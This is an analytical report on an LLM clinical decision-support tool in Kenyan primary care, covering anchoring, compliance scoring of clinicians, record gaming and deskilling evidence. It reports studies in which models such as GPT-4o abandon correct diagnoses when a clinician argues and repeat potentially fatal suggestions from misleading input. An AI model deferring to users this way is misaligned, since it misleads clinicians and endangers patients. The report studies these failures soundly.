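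Clinicians can still be subject to anchoring when they answer first. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. According to the summary in *What's the Difference?* (2026), an AI estimate that matched the pathologist's own mistake reinforced it, an effect called "false confirmation". A green tick beside a wrong diagnosis could reinforce the mistake in the same way.

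In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also about pathologists, the experts gave roughly equal weight to their own first judgement and the AI's figure in their final estimates. Time pressure seems to have increased this anchoring on the AI, but it weakened false confirmation, so its overall effect in a busy clinic is hard to predict.

### How a clinician's answer changes the model's

Everett and colleagues instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, then checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether it had. The model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. The sample covered only two of the six written cases.

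An overlapping team ran a larger follow-up, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction not to mimic it. The team repeated every run 20 times.

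The expert version of the reasoning came from the journal's published discussion and included the correct diagnosis. Adding it raised the share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses from 65.8% to 93.5%. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often, but some of that gain must be copying, since the clinician had already named it.

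For the misleading version, Lopez and colleagues removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than when they had only the case, a drop that was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o, the model Penda used in its 2025 study, dropped the most, by 29.8 points. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points with reasoning switched off and between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped almost nothing. A newer model would therefore probably help, although Penda avoided reasoning models because they were slow.

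The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Of the steps they rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs and 30% in more than half of the runs.

In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its final diagnosis. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97% of runs when the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. It also switched every time the clinician argued for the right diagnosis against its wrong one, so its agreement is almost no evidence of who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, switching to the wrong diagnosis in about 6% to 7% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

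AI Consult has no chat window, but a clinician who gets a red alert can add a sentence to the notes defending the diagnosis. This triggers a new check, and the added sentence could have an effect similar to arguing in a chat.

### A safety net that has read the wrong diagnosis

A model acting as a second reader is most useful when the clinician has made a mistake, but those are also the visits in which the clinician's notes are most likely to mislead it. As an illustration, suppose clinicians make the right diagnosis in 700 of 1,000 visits, and a model that reads only the findings is right 75% of the time whether or not the clinician is. Suppose also that reading the clinician's diagnosis makes the model 20 percentage points more accurate when the clinician is right and 30 points less accurate when the clinician is wrong. Lopez and colleagues found roughly this gain on average and roughly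 this loss for GPT-4o.

| Visits in which the model is right | Model reads only the findings | Model also reads the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right (700 visits) | 525 | 665 |
| Clinician wrong (300 visits) | 225 | 135 |
| All 1,000 visits | 750 | 800 |

The model's overall accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but the number of clinicians' errors it can catch falls from 225 to 135. In an evaluation that reported only overall accuracy, this would look like an improvement. The model also disagrees with a correct clinician in 35 visits instead of 175, which is a real benefit because each of those disagreements could become a false alert.

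The loss at Penda may be smaller than in this example. AI Consult prompts the model to look for problems in the clinician's diagnosis, which could make it less likely to accept a wrong one than if it were prompted to list its own diagnoses. Lopez and colleagues did not test a prompt to look for problems. Anchoring could explain why GPT-4o did not mention the negative streptococcus test in the tonsillitis case, but so could the wording of Penda's prompt.

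One fix would be to withhold the clinician's diagnosis from the model so that the model can't copy it. AI Consult already calls the model before the clinician enters a diagnosis. Penda could have the model list likely diagnoses at that stage, keep the list hidden, and compare it with the clinician's entry afterwards.

The notes would still reflect the clinician's suspicions, since a clinician who expects a cold asks about colds. But the clinician and the model would at least reach their conclusions separately, which protects the clinician's capacity to reason unaided. This would require one more call per visit and probably cause more interruptions, as the 175 disagreements in the example suggest.

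In one of two other fixes they tested, Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's reasoning saying that the clinician was not confident in it. For GPT-5 without reasoning, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. Software could add such a statement to every message without taking any of the clinician's time. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

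They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73% of the expert's helpful ones. Clinicians would notice little delay if the runs happened in parallel, but the model would cost Penda 20 times as much, or about $0.80 per patient. A few runs might provide most of the benefit.

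Both fixes make the model a more independent reviewer. They do little directly for clinician autonomy, and a model that disagrees more readily could interrupt clinicians more often.

### Warning clinicians about unreliable advice

Another approach is to tell the clinician how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial published in June. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families.

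Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the 14-point drop caused by flawed advice in the earlier trial in Pakistan, though the model and the comparison were different. Because physicians saw both cues together, it isn't possible to tell from the trial which one helped.

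The planted errors may also have made the cues look better than they would be in a clinic. Another LLM has a good chance of spotting a mistake that a researcher inserted into an otherwise sound answer. It may be less likely to spot a mistake that ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. If all three raters also read the clinician's wrong diagnosis, they could all anchor on it.

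The cues mainly protect the clinician's authority over the final decision, because they give grounds to reject bad advice. They do less to protect unaided reasoning, because a clinician can defer to the traffic light as easily as to the recommendation. The cues also take time, since the clinician needs a moment to read the light and longer to reconsider after a warning, and the software must wait for three more models. Rating every AI Consult response this way would add more than 20 model calls per visit.

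Using both could also confuse clinicians. The trial's light showed a rating of the model's advice, while AI Consult's colours show a rating of the clinician's work, so a clinician could see a red alert with a green light beside it.

A simpler cue would use the system's past record. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this cue on 272 members of the public, who predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 80% of the 40.

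| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every prediction, so it could not help people decide which ones to doubt. People given a cue that varied from case to case slightly outscored the AI, which was possible partly because people and the AI were so close in accuracy to begin with.

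*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same four researchers and a colleague at Harbor UCLA Medical Center, applies these results to physicians. It recommends the similar-case figure and describes it as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data support this less strongly. Behzad and colleagues made the cue misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction were nearly twice as high with the similar-case figure as with the prediction alone, and almost three times as high with the confidence score. The difference between the two cues was not statistically significant. When the cue was correctly low, both types made participants more likely to reject the error.

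Predicting incomes is also very different from treating patients. Participants found out after every prediction whether they had been right, so they could learn what the figures meant, whereas a clinician who sends a child home may never find out whether that was the right decision.

Like the traffic light, a similar-case figure leaves the final decision to the clinician and takes only a moment to read. Most of the work falls to whoever compiles the record. Penda already has a partial record, in the error rates that physicians found for each colour. To be useful, the figure would have to be specific to the kind of alert, such as a suspected kidney infection or a missing respiratory rate. Physicians would have to review enough cases of each kind, and repeat the review whenever Penda changed the model.

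### Changing what the advice contains

The content of the advice may affect reliance too, although the evidence is mixed. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But Zewe reports that clinicians in Xu and colleagues' study did best with a prediction alone, and that LLM explanations helped them least. Step-by-step reasoning gives clinicians something to check against their own, but it is more to read, and many of Penda's clinicians might be too busy to read it.

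Advice can also rule options out without recommending one, which leaves the clinician more of the decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested advice that named treatments to avoid. This advice had little effect on participants' decisions overall, whether it was good or bad. But when the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment plan, the share of decisions in favour of that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

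## What happens when managers measure how clinicians respond?

AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinician but logs each one. Penda's managers used that log to score clinicians on how often they acted on red alerts. Clinicians then acted on many more of them, and physicians found fewer errors in the clinicians' records. But the score is seriously flawed because it counts correct overrides against the clinician.

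### From log to score

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinical leaders could see what the clinician had written, what colour the model returned and how the final record read, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. Nobody can read that much, so they summarised it in one figure:

Left-in-red rate = visits in which the last response in at least one category is red ÷ all visits

A visit stops counting as left in red if the clinician's changes turn the response yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit still counts.

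The table below uses five invented visits. The last column shows what the result would have been if the software had run in shadow mode, so that the clinician saw no alerts and revised nothing.

| Visit | Model's responses | What the clinician did | Left in red? | Left in red in shadow mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green throughout | Carried on | No | No |
| 2 | Yellow for the notes | Ignored the bell | No | No |
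| 3 | Red for diagnosis, then green | Changed the diagnosis | No | Yes |
| 4 | Red for treatment | Acknowledged it and changed nothing | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Red for diagnosis, then green; red for treatment twice | Corrected the diagnosis and part of the treatment | Yes | Yes |

The rate is 40% with alerts and 60% in shadow mode. A manager who saw only the 40% rate could not tell whether the alerts were changing anything. Comparing the two rates shows that the alerts changed the result in one visit out of five. The measure is crude, though, since visit 5 counts the same as visit 4 even though the clinician acted on both alerts.

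For the clinicians without the tool, Penda ran it in shadow mode, generating alerts they didn't see. At the start of the study, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts was making very little difference.

Shadow mode also helps managers spot a misleading improvement. If Penda relaxed its prompts so that the model returned red less often, the rate would fall for all clinicians, including those who never saw an alert. If the rate fell only among clinicians with the tool, the cause must be something they saw or did.

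A clinic can no longer make this comparison once every clinician has the tool. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Penda could keep a small random share of visits in shadow mode, but that would mean hiding warnings from the clinicians treating those patients. In the 2025 study, one patient in the shadow-mode group died after red alerts that the clinician could not see.

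### Penda's campaign

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, thought they were generally good, and worried that clinicians were not acting on them. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a high left-in-red rate: clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. Unseen alerts need a software fix and unread ones need a change of habit, but disagreement may need no correction.

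OpenAI writes that clinicians often ignored red alerts in the first month because they did not know how important the alerts were. That may be true of some clinicians, although Penda had trained them at the start. The software was also unreliable that month, so some may not have seen the alerts they seemed to ignore.

The campaign began on 1 March 2025 and ran until the study ended seven weeks later. Much of it was persuasion. At teaching sessions, clinical leaders presented real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert, and discussed how this had improved care. Penda chose high-performing clinicians at each clinic as "peer champions", who showed colleagues how they used the tool and coached them weekly. Branch managers explained the tool's strengths and limits. The quality team also tracked how clinicians responded to the advice, offered individual coaching, and gave recognition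 to the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Each clinician with the tool also received their own left-in-red rate and was told which tenth of the group they were in. Many were surprised by how they compared. Korom and colleagues mention no penalties or effects on pay. They describe the ranking as encouragement for those who did well and a sign to others that they could improve.

A ranking like this can be quite unreliable. Only 57 clinicians had the tool, so each decile contained five or six people. If Penda calculated a rate over 70 visits, a clinician whose true rate was 20% could easily score from 11% to 29% by chance. Some clinics may also have sicker patients, which gives the model more to flag. Korom and colleagues found notable differences in error rates between clinics, but do not describe adjusting individual clinicians' rates for these differences.

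The teaching examples Korom and colleagues describe are all of clinicians who followed a red alert. Including a well-judged override would have shown clinicians that Penda valued their judgement as well as their compliance.

### What changed during the campaign

The left-in-red rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the rate in the shadow-mode group stayed near 40%. The tool's effect on errors also grew in three of the four categories:

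| Category | Reduction in errors in the first month | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions compared with clinicians without the tool. Few visits ended with a red alert for investigations, so a campaign to clear red alerts could change little in that category. The lack of improvement there is what one would expect if the campaign worked by getting clinicians to respond to red alerts.

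Korom and colleagues describe the tool's effect as significantly greater during the campaign, which somewhat overstates the evidence. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a difference between the periods at least this large about 7% of the time for treatment, 18% for diagnosis and 4% for history. The drop in the left-in-red rate is much clearer.

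Penda had also just fixed the slow and unreliable alerts, and clinicians had had a month of practice, so the campaign's effect can't be separated from the effects of these changes. Comparison with the shadow-mode group doesn't help, because its clinicians saw no alerts. Penda could have isolated the campaign's effect by giving the scores and coaching to a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

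Clinicians also differed widely in how they responded. For the clinician at the 10th percentile, who did better than about nine in ten colleagues on this measure, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% at the start to 0% by the end. The middle of the group also improved considerably, but at the 90th percentile the rate rose again towards the end of the campaign. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged. The clinicians may equally have had good reasons to disagree with the model, or have been discouraged by ranking near the bottom.

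A rate of zero is not necessarily good either. About 4% of the red alerts audited in the later trial contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so a clinician who receives 100 should expect to reject about four. A clinician who never leaves a visit in red over a long period is either following some bad advice or editing the record until the red alert clears.

### The trial without a campaign

The later trial began four days after the campaign ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool. Physicians still rated decisions more highly when clinicians had the tool, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on continuous pressure from managers.

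However, about half of the clinicians with the tool had probably just been through the campaign, and they may have kept the habits it taught. Although the trial put no extra pressure on clinicians, they still faced the pressure of Penda's normal monitoring, which, according to the trial's report, includes regular clinical audits, peer review and performance feedback through the medical record.

Clinicians fully followed about one in five of the red alerts that the trial's panel audited, but this does not show that compliance fell after the campaign ended. The trial did not publish a left-in-red rate, and a clinician who followed the most important part of an alert could have turned it yellow and still been counted as only partly compliant in the audit.

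### How well audit and feedback works

Audit and feedback is a standard method of quality assurance for clinicians. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, describes it as measuring a professional's practice, comparing it with a standard or target, and giving the professional the result. The aim is to encourage professionals to follow the standard.

Audit and feedback usually helps, but not by much. The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback*, published by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues in March 2025, included 292 randomised studies. On average, the method increased the share of cases in which professionals met the standard by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was only 2.7 points. A quarter of the measured outcomes did not improve or got worse, and a quarter improved by 8.6 points or more.

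Penda's results are in this range. If the underlying error rates were the same in both periods, the tool prevented about 2.4 treatment errors per 100 visits in the first month and 7.2 during the campaign, a gain of 4.8. For diagnosis, the gain was about 3.3. The software fixes probably account for part of both gains, so the campaign's own effect may have been closer to the review's median than to its mean.

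Penda also used several features that Ivers and colleagues associate with larger effects. It gave clinicians individual results, offered coaching, and involved local champions whom they already knew. Comparing professionals with top performers or a benchmark was also associated with larger effects, but comparing them with the average of all their peers was not. A decile shows clinicians where they rank in the whole group, which is not quite the same as showing them what the best clinicians do.

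Korom and colleagues expect longer campaigns to bring further gains. The review gives some reason for doubt, since studies that repeated the feedback found smaller effects than those that did not. These were different studies, and researchers may have repeated the feedback where the problem was harder to solve. But together with the slippage among Penda's highest-rate clinicians, the finding suggests the effect could fade.

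The review covers studies published up to June 2020. Only 9% of them took place in low- or middle-income countries, and in 81% the people receiving feedback were physicians. The larger difference from Penda is the standard used to judge clinicians. The studies mostly concerned prescribing and test-ordering, where an organisation can decide in advance what good practice is, whereas Penda used an LLM's opinion of each case. Penda wrote the LLM's instructions, but nobody checked each red response before it counted towards a clinician's score.

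### Two clinicians with the same score

The two clinicians below are invented. Each sees 100 patients and leaves 20 visits in red, and a reviewer then reads all 20 overrides.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-in-red rate | 20% | 20% |
| Justified overrides | 15 | 3 |
| Unjustified overrides | 5 | 17 |
| Unjustified overrides per 100 visits | 5 | 17 |

Their managers would put both in the same decile and might give both the same coaching, although B makes more than three times as many unjustified overrides. If the managers then asked both to halve their override rates, B could do so entirely by correcting mistakes, which would improve B's care. A has only five mistakes to correct, so A would also have to give up at least five justified overrides, which could make A's care worse.

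It is unclear how many of Penda's real overrides were justified. In the 2025 study, physicians accepted more than half of the diagnoses in visits left in red for diagnosis, but the panel in the later trial approved of only 8% of outright rejections. The two figures measure different things, since a clinician can wrongly ignore advice to repeat a measurement and still reach the right diagnosis.

The left-in-red rate also leaves out most errors. The confidence intervals that Korom and colleagues publish imply that visits left in red for treatment contained only about a quarter of the treatment errors that physicians found, and visits left in red for diagnosis contained about a sixth of the diagnostic errors. The rest were in visits that ended yellow or green, which do not affect the score. A clinician could have a low left-in-red rate and still make many mistakes that the model does not flag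 as serious or does not flag at all.

The rate is still useful despite these flaws. It was easy to calculate, it showed that clinicians were barely responding to the alerts, and a sudden rise at one clinic could reveal a software fault. It works much better as a sign that something needs investigating than as a grade for an individual.

### Clearing a red without changing the care

A clinician can clear a red alert by correcting the care or by changing only the record. For example, a red alert about a child's missing respiratory rate will probably clear once the clinician types a plausible number, even if they didn't count the child's breaths.

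Other changes are less dishonest but still do nothing for the patient, such as writing down an answer the patient has already given or adding a sentence that defends the diagnosis. Because the model has no memory of its earlier alert, even a small rewording could turn a borderline red into a yellow.

Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes after the campaign began. Their median note grew from about 500 characters at the start of the study to 600 in the week of 10 March, while the median for clinicians without the tool grew from 400 to 450. The increase could reflect better care or just records that look better.

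Some of the improvement was probably real, since inappropriate prescriptions were also less common with the tool. But physicians who see only the record cannot detect an invented measurement. A clinic that ties scores to the model's responses should occasionally check the record against the visit, for instance by having an observer sit in or asking patients whether the clinician examined them.

The risk of gaming also depends on how managers use the score. Clinicians have little reason to invent a respiratory rate if they receive the score privately with an offer of help, but they have more if they expect it to affect a promotion or contract.

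### Other ways to use the log

Reviewing a sample of overrides would address the most serious weakness of the left-in-red rate. Five randomly chosen overrides per clinician would usually be enough to tell clinicians A and B apart, because a reviewer would find at least three of the five justified about 93% of the time for A and less than 1% of the time for B. Reviewing five a month for each of Penda's roughly 100 clinicians would mean about 6,000 reviews a year, similar to the number of records that physicians rated for the 2025 study.

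Most clinicians will be harder to tell apart than A and B, and reviewers have their own biases. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the on-request version and found that one reviewer had raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns about the model's advice, and that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. Penda should therefore spread each clinician's overrides among several reviewers and let the clinician explain anything the record leaves out.

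When a clinician leaves an alert in red, the software could also ask for a reason, such as "patient declined", "drug unavailable" or "I disagree". This would separate deliberate overrides from alerts that the clinician never read. But it would add another interruption, and busy clinicians might pick whichever option was quickest.

Managers can also use the same log to evaluate the alerts. One clinician complained that after a "stat dose", a single dose given immediately, the tool "flags red saying the management is incomplete". If many clinicians override the same kind of alert, the prompt is more likely to be at fault than their judgement. Agweyu and colleagues give an example from the on-request version in which the model's advice reflected the wording of Penda's prompt rather than the patient's needs. Sorting overrides by type of alert would help Penda find such faults without ranking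 clinicians.

Agweyu and colleagues also suggest testing systems that show the advice only to a supervising physician, or that use it for training separately from individual visits. A supervisor could discard bad alerts before raising the others with the clinician, who would then answer to a person. But the advice might arrive after the patient had left, losing the main benefit of continuous advice. Training clinicians with the advice is easier to combine with the present system, and TIME reports that Penda has ideas for customised training guides based on the model's feedback.

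### When advice becomes an instruction

A clinician who thinks the model is slightly more likely to be wrong than right should override it. If an override also lowers their rank, they may wait until they are much surer the model is wrong, even though they still have formal authority over the decision.

This pressure can still improve care. In the formula for reliance, M is the share of decisions in which only the model is right, and C is the share in which only the clinician is right. Suppose scoring makes clinicians more compliant with all advice, good and bad, so that the adoption rate rises by x and the resistance rate falls by x:

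Change in accuracy from scoring = x × (M − C)

If x is 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by 3 points for a clinician with M at 20% and C at 5%, even though scoring has not improved their judgement. It falls by 1.6 points for a specialist with M at 4% and C at 12%. The trial panel approved of so few rejections that M is probably larger than C for most of Penda's clinicians, at least when the alert is red, so the campaign probably did more good than harm on average. But it puts the same pressure on Penda's best clinicians, whose overrides are the most likely to be right.

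There is little direct evidence of how clinicians felt about being scored. All 36 respondents to the 2025 survey about the tool said that it improved the quality of their care. The survey was anonymous, which makes this more credible, but 37% of the clinicians with the tool did not respond, and they may have included the disengaged ones. Its questions were also about the tool, not the ranking. One respondent's complaint that "the AI rates me red" suggests that the clinician took the colour as a personal grade. Njeri also treated the advice as an assessment of her work when she praised the tool to NPR by comparing it to a superior.

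The interviews by Obong’o and colleagues are more detailed, but they cover the on-request version, before Penda began ranking clinicians by their left-in-red rates. Clinicians said training and support from colleagues had eased their early fears. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* cites these interviews as evidence that clinicians saw the tool as preserving their autonomy. The interviews are reasonable evidence about a tool clinicians could choose to open, but not about one that reviews every visit and produces a score.

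Clinicians, or a union representing them, could reasonably want to know who sees the scores, whether managers may use them in decisions about pay or dismissal, and how to challenge a wrong alert. Legal limits on the use of override data may settle some of these questions, but Penda could answer all of them in a written policy. Under the same policy, Penda could also leave overrides that a reviewer finds justified out of a clinician's score, which would give clinician A a rate of 5% and clinician B a rate of 17%.

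## Do clinicians learn from the advice or come to depend on it?

As the 2025 study went on, Penda's clinicians got fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they learned something from AI Consult. It is much less certain that they became better at treating patients without it, because Penda did not test them with the tool switched off. Researchers have tested doctors who perform colonoscopies without AI, but the results conflict.

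### What the first response measures

Korom and colleagues' evidence that clinicians learn from the advice is the started-red rate, the share of visits in which the first response in at least one category is red. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. Among clinicians without it, whose alerts the software logged in shadow mode, the rate stayed between 45% and 50%.

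The model's first response can show what a clinician does before being corrected, because when the clinician enters a prescription and moves on, the model assesses it before giving any advice about treatment. Suppose the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, sees a red alert and removes the drug. The visit still counts as having started red. If the clinician learns from the alert and does not prescribe the antibiotic to the next patient with a cold, that visit need not start red.

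The fall in the started-red rate is also evidence against one simple kind of dependence. If clinicians had trusted the tool to catch their mistakes and become careless with their first entries, the rate would have risen.

For treatment alone, the rate fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues describe this as avoiding one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients, but "error" here means a red response from the model, which a physician may not have agreed with. Clinicians who answered the survey called AI Consult "a learning tool" and wrote that it "sharpens my skills". One reported being more thoughtful about medication that clinicians give unnecessarily for certain conditions. But such impressions can be wrong. The health workers in Kano also believed that an LLM's feedback was helping them, but physicians who examined the same patients saw almost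 no improvement.

### Other reasons for the fall

Clinicians may have learned to write notes that the model is less likely to flag. Their notes grew longer during the study, and a fuller note has fewer gaps to flag. They may also have learned to finish typing before clicking away from a note, because leaving it half-finished risks a red alert. Clinicians in shadow mode saw no alerts and had no reason to learn either habit, so the comparison with them cannot rule out these explanations.

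Earlier alerts in the same visit may also have improved later entries. If a red alert leads a clinician to change the diagnosis from a bladder infection to a kidney infection, the first prescription is more likely to be right. The clinician then appears to have known the treatment unaided, even though the alert helped a few minutes earlier. This could explain a constant difference, and also a gradual fall, because clinicians acted on more alerts once Penda's compliance campaign began.

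Korom and colleagues argue against this second explanation by noting that the started-red rate also fell for history alone, which comes at the beginning of the visit. That is a good argument, but history is also the part of the record that better note-writing would improve most. Treatment depends less on how much the clinician writes, but it comes after advice on four other parts of the record. Neither result rules out both explanations, and clinicians may have learned partly from their colleagues' coaching.

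Penda could narrow this down with data it already has. Physicians could rate first entries from the first and last weeks of the study without knowing the date or the group. They could focus on decisions that depend little on the length of the notes, such as whether the patient needed an antibiotic. But this would still measure how clinicians performed when they knew the tool was about to check their work.

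### When endoscopists worked without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The endoscopists in this study are doctors who search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the live video.

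Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021. It then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

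| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Critics have offered several other explanations. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. But their total workload probably grew by less than that, which weakens the objection. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to see more patients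 from the waiting list.

But the suspension strengthens another objection, that the patients were different. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of this difference probably remained after the adjustment, which used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or older. She also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

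In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that a fall in detection in several centres and among most of the endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". That pattern makes a problem at a single centre unlikely, but the suspension was national and would have affected all four centres at once. Detection with AI was also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping, something else must have lowered detection, possibly a loss of skill or a change in the patients.

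The two results that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill are weaker evidence than they seem. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that was proportionally about the same as the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. The detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly either, but advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a proportional fall of that size.

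Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a box on the screen may look less carefully on days when no box will appear. Patients are no safer if the cause is habit, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study is about image recognition, and its results may not apply to AI Consult. The colonoscopy AI marks the screen while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can leave part of the search to the software. AI Consult comments after the clinician has entered a decision, so the clinician practises making one in every visit. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites evidence from aviation that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to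 do next. Diagnosing and deciding are closer to a clinical officer's work than spotting a polyp is.

### Two studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) removed the AI completely. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. Seven of them were inexperienced, with no more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

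| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on and had no clear effect afterwards, good or bad. They seem to have kept more than half of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before they had used AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

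The experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. Their result (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss. The inexperienced doctors took about two years to complete the study.

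Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), counts against this. It covered three years at a hospital where half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, although the doctors were using AI in the same period. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 endoscopists, far more than the Polish or Norwegian study, but it was not randomised. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

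Together, these studies make lasting deskilling from colonoscopy AI look less likely than the Polish result alone does, but none of them can rule it out.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

An experienced clinician can lose a skill by not practicing it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

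A beginner may never learn the skill. The same article describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. This is a greater concern for newly qualified clinical officers. It is also harder to detect, because a clinician who has always had the tool has no earlier unaided score, so the only useful comparison is with similar clinicians who trained without it.

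AI does not always hold trainees back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each, the doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, possibly a habit they picked up from the AI's frequent alerts. But with so few doctors and no random assignment, the AI-trained doctors may simply have been better endoscopists.

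*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* tested an LLM with 44 second-year students. Teachers rated the students' preparation and contributions to group discussion more highly when the students had used it. The students did not remember significantly more later, so the higher ratings were not clear evidence of lasting learning.

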